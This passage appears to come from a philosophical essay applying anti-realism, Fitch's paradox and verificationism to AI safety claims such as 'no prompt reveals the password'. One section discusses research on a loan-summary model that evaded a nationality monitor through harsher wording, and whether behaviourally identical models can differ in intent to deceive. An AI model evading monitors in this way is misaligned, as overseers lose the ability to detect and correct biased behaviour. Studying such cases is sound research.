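Realists usually attack the fifth step, the claim that speakers cannot show through their use of language that they grasp an undetectable truth condition. One reply is that people understand a sentence by understanding its parts and how they fit together. We can show that we understand "Socrates", "sneezed", "in his sleep" and the past tense by using them in sentences that we can check, so we don't have to demonstrate our understanding of each new combination separately.

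Anti-realists accept that meaning is built from parts, but ask what each part contributes. People learn "every" from sentences like "Every light in this room is off", where they can check each light. They might have learnt only to expect each check to succeed, or what it is for all the cases to hold whether or not a check is possible. Their behaviour in the room fits both. Dummett suspected that realists imagine a being who can survey infinitely many cases at once, and assume that our sentences mean what they would mean for such a being.

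McDowell's reply concerns conditions that people can sometimes detect, but not always. We can often see that someone is in pain, and what we say and do then shows that we know what pain is. Someone who hides their pain is in the same condition. Similarly, people who see a chatbot print a password know what it is for a prompt to reveal the password, and they can apply that idea to a prompt nobody will ever try. The reply seems right for pain, past events and a single untried prompt. It is less helpful for Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody ever simply observes that infinitely many even numbers are all sums of two primes.

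Peter Strawson argued in the 1970s that speakers do enough to show they understand a sentence if they respond properly to several kinds of recognisable situation. These include situations that settle whether the sentence is true, situations that provide weaker evidence, and situations that show no evidence will be available. A historian who says, "The only witness died that night, so we'll never know whether Socrates sneezed" uses the sentence "Socrates sneezed" correctly, and seems to understand it as being about Socrates, not the evidence.

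In 2002, Alexander Miller built on McDowell and Strawson to distinguish a strong and a weak version of Dummett's challenge. The strong version is, roughly, that nothing in a person's use of language could show that they grasp a truth condition that might hold undetected. The weak version is that we never have to credit anyone with such a grasp to explain how they use language, because an ability to recognise evidence would explain the same behaviour. Miller argued that anti-realists in effect concede that realists can meet the strong version. He thought that nobody had given a good reason for posing the weak version, and that realists could meet it anyway.

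Only the strong version would show that realism conflicts with the public nature of language. If use fits both accounts equally well, it gives no reason to prefer realism, but it doesn't refute realism either. The choice between the accounts would then be underdetermined, like the choice between the two networks that give the same outputs on every test.

Realists also point to ordinary and scientific practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. People readily say that the number of dinosaurs was either odd or even, whatever anyone believes, and nearly all mathematicians and scientists use classical logic. Anti-realists answer that this shows only how widespread the realist mistake is, but they then have to explain why reasoning based on a mistake has been so successful.

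### Fitch's paradox

If no truth is beyond all possible recognition, then for every truth, it is possible that someone knows it. In 1963, Frederic Fitch published an argument that this modest-sounding principle has an absurd consequence. He got the argument from an anonymous referee of one of his earlier papers. The referee turned out to be Alonzo Church, the logician who later refuted Ayer's criterion.

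Suppose that a certain prompt would make a chatbot print its password, but nobody ever tries the prompt or works out the result. Let p be the statement "This prompt reveals the password," and let u be "p, and nobody ever knows that p." The argument is:

1. By assumption, u is true.
2. If every truth can be known, someone could know u.
3. That person would know p, because p is part of u.
4. People can know only what is true, so the second part of u would also be true, and nobody would ever know p.
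5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody could know u. If every truth can be known, u is therefore not true after all.

The same argument works for any statement in place of p. If every truth can be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In classical logic, it follows that each truth, including the exact number of dinosaurs, is known by somebody at some time.

Anyone could discover p by entering the prompt, but doing so would make the second part of u false.

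Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist does not have to accept the final conclusion. The argument proves that if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows p. To conclude that somebody does know p, an intuitionist would need a way to identify a person who knows it. Dummett later accepted this answer. It avoids the conclusion that every truth is known by somebody, but an intuitionist still has to deny that there are truths nobody will ever know. The untried prompt seems to be an obvious source of such truths.

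Others restrict the principle. Neil Tennant excluded u by applying the principle only to statements that a person could know without contradiction. In 2001 Dummett proposed applying it only to basic statements and explaining the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts. Under his proposal, p must be knowable but u need not be.

These restrictions block the paradox, but they make the manifestation argument harder to defend. Nobody could verify u, yet we easily understand it, apparently because we understand "This prompt reveals the password", "and", "nobody" and "knows". If understanding the parts is enough here, an anti-realist must explain why it is not enough for Goldbach's conjecture. One possible explanation is that u concerns particular prompts and people, whereas the conjecture covers infinitely many numbers.

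### "Either this model is safe on every input or some input is unsafe"

A realist accepts this sentence for any model with a definite specification. An intuitionist first asks whether there is a method for settling it.

If the chatbot with the password always gives the same answer to the same prompt and accepts at most 1,000 tokens, trying every prompt is a method for deciding whether it is safe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts. Nobody could try them all, but the procedure would end after a known number of steps, so the intuitionist accepts that the chatbot is either safe on every prompt or unsafe on some prompt.

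If understanding must show in what people can do, it is not clear why this answer should count a procedure that nobody could carry out. Strict finitists count only procedures that people can actually complete. Dummett rejected their view because the limit is too vague. If people can complete a procedure of some length, they can surely complete one that is one step longer, and repeating this reasoning leads to procedures of any length. That may be a good objection to strict finitism, but it doesn't explain how anyone's use of language shows a grasp of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ checks. The intuitionist can say that a longer life and more computers would be enough to finish the checks, whereas an infinite list can never be finished. A realist may reply that both cases go far beyond what people can do.

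Now suppose the chatbot accepts prompts of any length. If some prompt reveals the password, trying prompts in order of length will eventually find it, but otherwise the search never ends. Without a proof about this chatbot or some other way to settle the question, the intuitionist withholds assent from the sentence. They do not deny it either, because showing that no prompt reveals the password would establish that the chatbot is safe on every prompt.

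An infinite domain isn't always an obstacle. The intuitionist accepts that f is safe on all of the infinitely many numbers from 0 to 1 because there is a proof.

Classical logicians and intuitionists can also disagree about what a proof of danger establishes. Suppose someone derives a contradiction from the assumption that the chatbot is safe on every prompt, but does not find an unsafe prompt. In classical logic, it follows that some prompt is unsafe. An intuitionist concludes only that the assumption is false. Followers of the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who otherwise reason much like intuitionists, accept the classical conclusion in this case, because a search through the prompts in order cannot go on forever without finding an unsafe one.

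The standard argument that any yes-or-no question about a single program is decidable also depends on bivalence, because it assumes that either "yes" or "no" is already the right answer. Nobody knows which answer is right for the program that calls delete_file only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so an intuitionist would not call the question of its safety decidable until someone proved or refuted the conjecture. A realist and an intuitionist would disagree about whether the program is already either safe or unsafe, but they would agree that a call to delete_file would show it to be unsafe and that a proof of the conjecture acceptable to both would show it to be safe.

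## Whether a safety claim needs a verification procedure to mean something

Realists and intuitionists both think it makes sense to ask whether a program is safe, even if nobody can tell. The following argument implies that it often doesn't:

1. A claim is meaningful only if an effective procedure would settle it.
2. No effective procedure settles how a learned model behaves on all untested inputs.
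3. Therefore, claims about how a learned model behaves on all untested inputs are meaningless.

If this is right, a company's promise that its chatbot will never reveal a password is meaningless. So is a critic's reply that some prompt will make the chatbot reveal it, because, as Hempel argued, a claim and its negation are either both meaningful or both meaningless.

### What counts as having a procedure

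The argument is valid only if "effective procedure" means the same thing in both premises. Taken literally, premise 1 excludes nothing, because any single yes-or-no question is decidable, as Poonen notes in *Undecidable problems* (2012). The physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends this to any finite number of questions. Suppose a company makes one claim about each of its 40 models. There are 2⁴⁰ possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the right one is an effective procedure, even if nobody knows which list is right. In classical logic, every claim about a particular model therefore passes premise 1, and premise 2 is false.

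Whether a claim means something can hardly depend on which other claims we group it with. It would if we instead required a procedure that works for a whole class of claims, because every claim belongs to many classes. For example, the claim that f is at least 0.4 from 0 to 1 belongs both to the claims about ReLU networks, which are decidable, and to the claims about programs in general, which are not.

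A third version of premise 1 requires that people know the procedure. This version does exclude some claims, and at least one major philosopher held a similar view.

### Four requirements for meaning

Philosophers have asked for different things before they count a claim as meaningful:

- A decision procedure: people know a method that is certain to settle the claim.
- A recognisable certificate: people could tell a good proof or counterexample from a bad one if they saw it, even if they have no method for finding one.
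- Relevant evidence: something that people could find out would count for or against the claim.
- A fixed specification: the claim determines which behaviour, on which inputs, would make it false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein in his middle period, around 1930, counted an expression as a mathematical proposition only if we know a proof of it, a refutation of it, or a procedure for deciding it. He did not accept Goldbach's conjecture as a proposition, although Brouwer did. He thought a proof would give the conjecture a sense it had not had before.

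Dummett required only that people be able to recognise a certificate. The strict early version of the Vienna Circle's criterion similarly required that a factual statement have a finite set of possible observations that would be conclusive. Ayer and Carnap later required only relevant evidence. Realists require a truth condition, which a fixed specification provides.

A claim can meet the evidence requirement without a fixed specification. For example, a collision is evidence against "The robot keeps a safe distance," even if nobody has said what distance is safe.

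### Which models premise 2 is true of

Premise 2 is false for ReLU networks with linear specifications and for transformers that read at most a fixed number of tokens. Undecidability results do apply to some classes of models, such as transformers that use exact arithmetic and read texts of any length. According to Pérez-Acle, these results apply to an AI agent only if three conditions hold: the agent can submit programs that carry out any computation, with no fixed limit on running time; the rule concerns what a program visibly does rather than its text; and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. The results therefore don't apply to an agent whose programs must stop after ten minutes.

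Even where the theorems apply, they don't support premise 1. Pérez-Acle notes that each of the rules he studied has a short, exact description in ordinary arithmetic and lacks only a checking procedure. The undecidability proofs depend on these descriptions. The proofs show that any program that always gives a verdict is wrong about some case, and a verdict can be wrong only if the question has a meaning.

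Premise 2 is more plausible if "effective procedure" means one that people can actually finish. Nobody can try every prompt on a large language model, and nobody has a proof that would make this unnecessary. But premise 1 then makes meaning depend on computing power. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a company could try all 2.5 billion two-token prompts but not all of the roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. "No prompt of two tokens reveals the password" would therefore be meaningful, and the same claim about five tokens would not, although anyone who understands one understands the other. The claim about three tokens, which covers 125 trillion prompts, might be meaningful to a company with a large data centre but not to its customers.

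### A program that tests the Riemann hypothesis

The claim about f satisfies all four requirements because a few lines of arithmetic settle it. Other claims about programs satisfy only some of them.

Write σ(n) for the sum of the whole numbers that divide n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n above 1,

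σ(n) < Hₙ + exp(Hₙ)·ln(Hₙ).

The divisors of 12, for example, add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A program could try every n, calculating the right-hand side to more and more decimal places, and call delete_file if it finds that σ(n) is larger. This program would be safe exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true. People have built similar programs. Aaronson's *Three announcements* describes one with 744 states (internal settings) that halts exactly if the hypothesis is false.

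Nobody would have learned much by running the program. Lagarias's proof includes a computer check of every n up to 5,040, but he notes that any counterexample would be very large. Before 20 November 2026, nobody knew a procedure that was sure to settle whether the program was safe. By Wittgenstein's standard, "This program never calls delete_file" had no sense until that day, although the program had not changed.

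The mathematicians who checked Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seem to have established that it proves the very proposition mathematicians had wondered about. Wittgenstein thought it unintelligible to say this of any proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Lean's library of mathematics contains a statement of the hypothesis that experts have carefully vetted. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it was the one Alpöge had proved.

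Even if the tools compare only strings of symbols and not their meanings, as Wittgenstein could reply, the experts who vetted the statement had to judge whether it expressed the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to see how they could do so if the hypothesis had no sense. It is also hard to say what Lagarias proved in 2001 if neither the hypothesis nor his inequality meant anything at the time.

Wittgenstein's view was also stricter than premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as denying that any expression about an infinite domain is a proposition, even a theorem with an accepted proof. By that standard, "f is at least 0.4 for every real number from 0 to 1" is not a proposition.

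### A program that looks for a contradiction in set theory

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Suppose a program generates every proof in ZF, one after another, and calls delete_file if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program is safe if and only if ZF is consistent.

Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF can prove that the program is safe only if ZF is inconsistent, in which case the program is unsafe. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first small, explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle, a 7,910-state machine described in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Vladimir Reshetnikov had reduced the number of states to 215 by 21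 October 2026, with a machine that searches for a proof that 0 = 1.

If ZF can neither prove nor refute that the program is safe, then the program is safe. If the program ever called delete_file, it would do so after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps would be a proof in ZF that the program is unsafe. Poonen uses the same reasoning for equations. If ZF with the axiom of choice cannot settle whether an equation has whole-number solutions, the equation has none, because a solution would itself prove that one exists. This argument does not give a proof of safety within ZF, because ZF cannot prove that it cannot settle the question.

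The claim that the program is safe still has a fully fixed specification. Everyone knows what a violation would be and could check one. Safety can also be proved in stronger theories, such as set theory with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets called subtle cardinals. But anyone who doubts that ZF is consistent has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory, and a machine with 493 states already searches for a contradiction in a theory of that kind. A proof of danger therefore meets Dummett's requirement easily, but whether a proof of safety meets it is debatable.

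For Ayer and Carnap, claims about what these programs do are mathematical and don't need support from experience. Carnap knew of Gödel's theorem, and in 1934 he defined "analytic" so that every sentence of arithmetic is either analytic or contradictory, whether or not anyone can prove it.

### A language model with a fixed context length

Suppose the chatbot with the password is deterministic and its context length, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, is 1,000. Trying every prompt is then a decision procedure for the claim that no prompt reveals the password, though there are too many prompts for anyone to try them all.

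Even Wittgenstein's view allows the claim about the language model. He thought an enormous list of statements differs in kind from an endless one, because a person can start checking an enormous list and lacks only the time to finish, but nobody can even try to check infinitely many statements. His requirement therefore excludes the Riemann hypothesis until it is proved, but it doesn't exclude the claim about the language model, which is the kind of claim the argument was supposed to exclude.

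| Claim | Known decision procedure | Recognisable certificate | Relevant evidence | Fixed specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f is at least 0.4 on [0, 1] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program that tests Lagarias's inequality is safe | Only since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program that looks for a contradiction in ZF is safe | No | For danger, yes; for safety, only in a stronger theory | Yes | Yes |
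| No prompt of up to 1,000 tokens reveals the password | Yes, but nobody could finish it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two models that agree on every input have different intentions | No | Only if "intention" refers to a stated mechanism | Only if "intention" refers to something people can investigate | Not until someone defines "intention" |

### Two models that differ only in intention

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learnt to describe the other applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues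 think a habit is more likely, because the training task was narrow.

Two such models, A and B, could give the same output for every input. A predicts whether the monitor will object and uses that prediction to select its output, while B responds by habit, without making such a prediction. Many people would say that A intends to deceive the monitor and B does not.

A and B never behave differently, which is a stronger condition than passing the same tests. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes models that react to a test by accident from those that do so to serve a goal, and notes that testers cannot tell them apart by their behaviour within the test. But those models may behave differently outside it. Smith and colleagues suggest investigating deception by changing the prompt so that a model has different beliefs, then checking whether it acts differently. For example, researchers might tell A that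 nobody is monitoring it. This test cannot separate A from B, because B has a habit that produces the same response to that prompt.

A and B have the same outputs, so any specification of inputs and outputs is true of both or neither. Their intentions could still matter if somebody trained them further. In a new task, A might use its ability to predict a monitor's reaction, while B would have to learn a new habit.

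Unlike B, A predicts the monitor's likely objection, and researchers could also look for the activity inside A that represents this prediction. If they found it, they could overwrite it with the activity for "no objection". If A then started to mention nationality, this would be evidence that the prediction controls its choice of words.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows when experiments of this kind can succeed. It compares two small networks, one with a loop and one in which signals travel only forwards. Researchers who set the input and read the output two steps later get the same results from both networks, however often they try. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials on average, and recording all four units gives those odds after about four trials.

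The general result uses a quantity D*, the average information each trial gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the experimenters allow a probability α of wrongly asserting a claim, they need at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average to be sure of establishing it when it is true. With α at 5 percent and D* at 0.01, this is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. For A and B, D* is zero for experiments on inputs and outputs but may be above zero for experiments on internal activity.

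He and colleagues also found such differences in trained language models. Two versions of one model, trained identically except for their random starting points, answered the same kind of question with 99 and 97 percent accuracy. In one version, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) was enough to carry the answer, while the other needed five. A claim about how a model computes its answers can therefore have content that no list of its answers would provide.

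Looking inside a network doesn't always help, though. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, they found cases where very different mechanisms fit the same recordings. They measured the difference by integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. The recordings were consistent with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, out of a possible 1.21.

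A more basic problem is that a mechanism is not obviously an intention. Smith and colleagues warn that the facts about current language models may not determine which beliefs and goals they have. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that networks do not directly encode goals. Its evidence is an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier that read only the networks' weights could not learn to identify each network's task. But this may show only that the classifier was too weak. If two networks have learnt to sort points differently, running them on a few points should reveal the difference.

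Whether the claim about A and B is meaningful depends on what "intention" means. If an intention is a pattern in what a model would do in response to any input, A and B have the same intentions, and the claim that they differ is false rather than meaningless. If intending to deceive means containing a prediction of somebody's beliefs that controls the output, the claim is meaningful and may be true. People could then agree about A and B but disagree about whether this is a good definition of intention.

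Suppose someone says that two copies of the same model file, running on identical computers with identical inputs, differ in intention. No test, recording or further training could provide evidence for this. Ayer and Carnap would reject the claim as having no factual content. A realist wouldn't require evidence, but would still need to know what the difference consists in. Unless the speaker can explain that, the claim lacks even a fixed specification.

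### Meaning and the right to assert

A much more plausible argument accepts that an unverifiable safety claim means something but concludes that nobody is entitled to assert it. It is plausible because people rely on assertions. If an engineer says that a chatbot never reveals passwords, a hospital may decide against any other protection. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that people should assert only what they know, while others think good reasons are enough. By either standard, 1,000 tests without a failure do not entitle the engineer to say that the chatbot never reveals passwords.

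Mathematicians understood the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had warrant, the right to assert it as a theorem, so a claim can have meaning without warrant. Its proof shows that people can also be entitled to assert a claim without understanding why it is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November 2026, after several independent programs had checked it. The day before, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that nobody understood the proof's many steps, and quoted the mathematician Maksym Radziwill's complaint that the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that his checks found no errors, though his 265-page guide to the proof relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

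The argument goes too far if "unverifiable" means only that no proof is available. ZF cannot prove that the program that searches for a contradiction in ZF is safe. But two of the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with proofs that they can never accept a false proof, and those guarantees depend on set theory. They would be worthless if set theory contained a contradiction. Anyone who relies on them is already assuming that set theory is consistent, so it would be odd to forbid them to say that the search program is safe.

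Whether people are entitled to assert a claim also depends on how they investigated it. He et al. tested claims about which attention heads carry an answer. When they measured every candidate on 100 prompts and reported the result, they asserted false claims close to the threshold 38 percent of the time. Their own method limits the chance of wrongly asserting a claim to a level chosen in advance, such as 5 percent. It established 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

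People can also use claims they are not entitled to assert, such as the claim that no prompt reveals the password. A customer can ask whether any prompt does, a researcher can look for one, and a supplier can sign a contract to pay compensation if someone finds one. The contract is enforceable because both sides could recognise such a prompt, even if neither knows whether one exists. A critic who says that some prompt will reveal the password also needs evidence.

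### Rewording a safety statement

Suppose a company says, "Our chatbot never reveals the stored password." This doesn't say whether a hint counts as revealing it, which prompts the claim covers, or how anyone found out. After some testing, the company might be entitled to say this instead:

"We drew 30,000 prompts independently and at random from those that customers sent in October. We ran version 3 of the chatbot once on each, with its normal settings, and searched the answers for the twelve characters of the password in their original order. We found none. With 95 percent confidence, version 3 prints the password in this form in reply to at most 1 in 10,000 prompts drawn in the same way."

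The domain is the prompts customers sent in October, and the specification is that the answer does not contain the twelve characters in order. The method is random sampling and a text search. The limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from the 3/n rule, which applies when no test fails.

The new statement is weaker, but its readers can see what to question. A security expert can object that it covers only prompts drawn at random from October's, and attackers don't choose their prompts that way. A customer can point out that the chatbot might print the password backwards. Santos-Grueiro recommends reading all behavioural tests this way, as limits on what a model does under stated conditions rather than as proof of a general property such as alignment.

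The company can also keep the word "never" by changing the system. Suppose it adds a simple program that reads each answer before the customer does and withholds any answer that contains the password. The company can then say, "For every prompt, no answer that the filter releases contains the twelve characters of the password in order." It can support this claim with a proof about the filter, and the proof covers untested prompts of any length. The company has to state the assumption that its servers run the filter as written and send every answer through it, instead of stating a confidence level. The specification is still narrow, because the chatbot could give the first six characters in one answer and the other six in the next.
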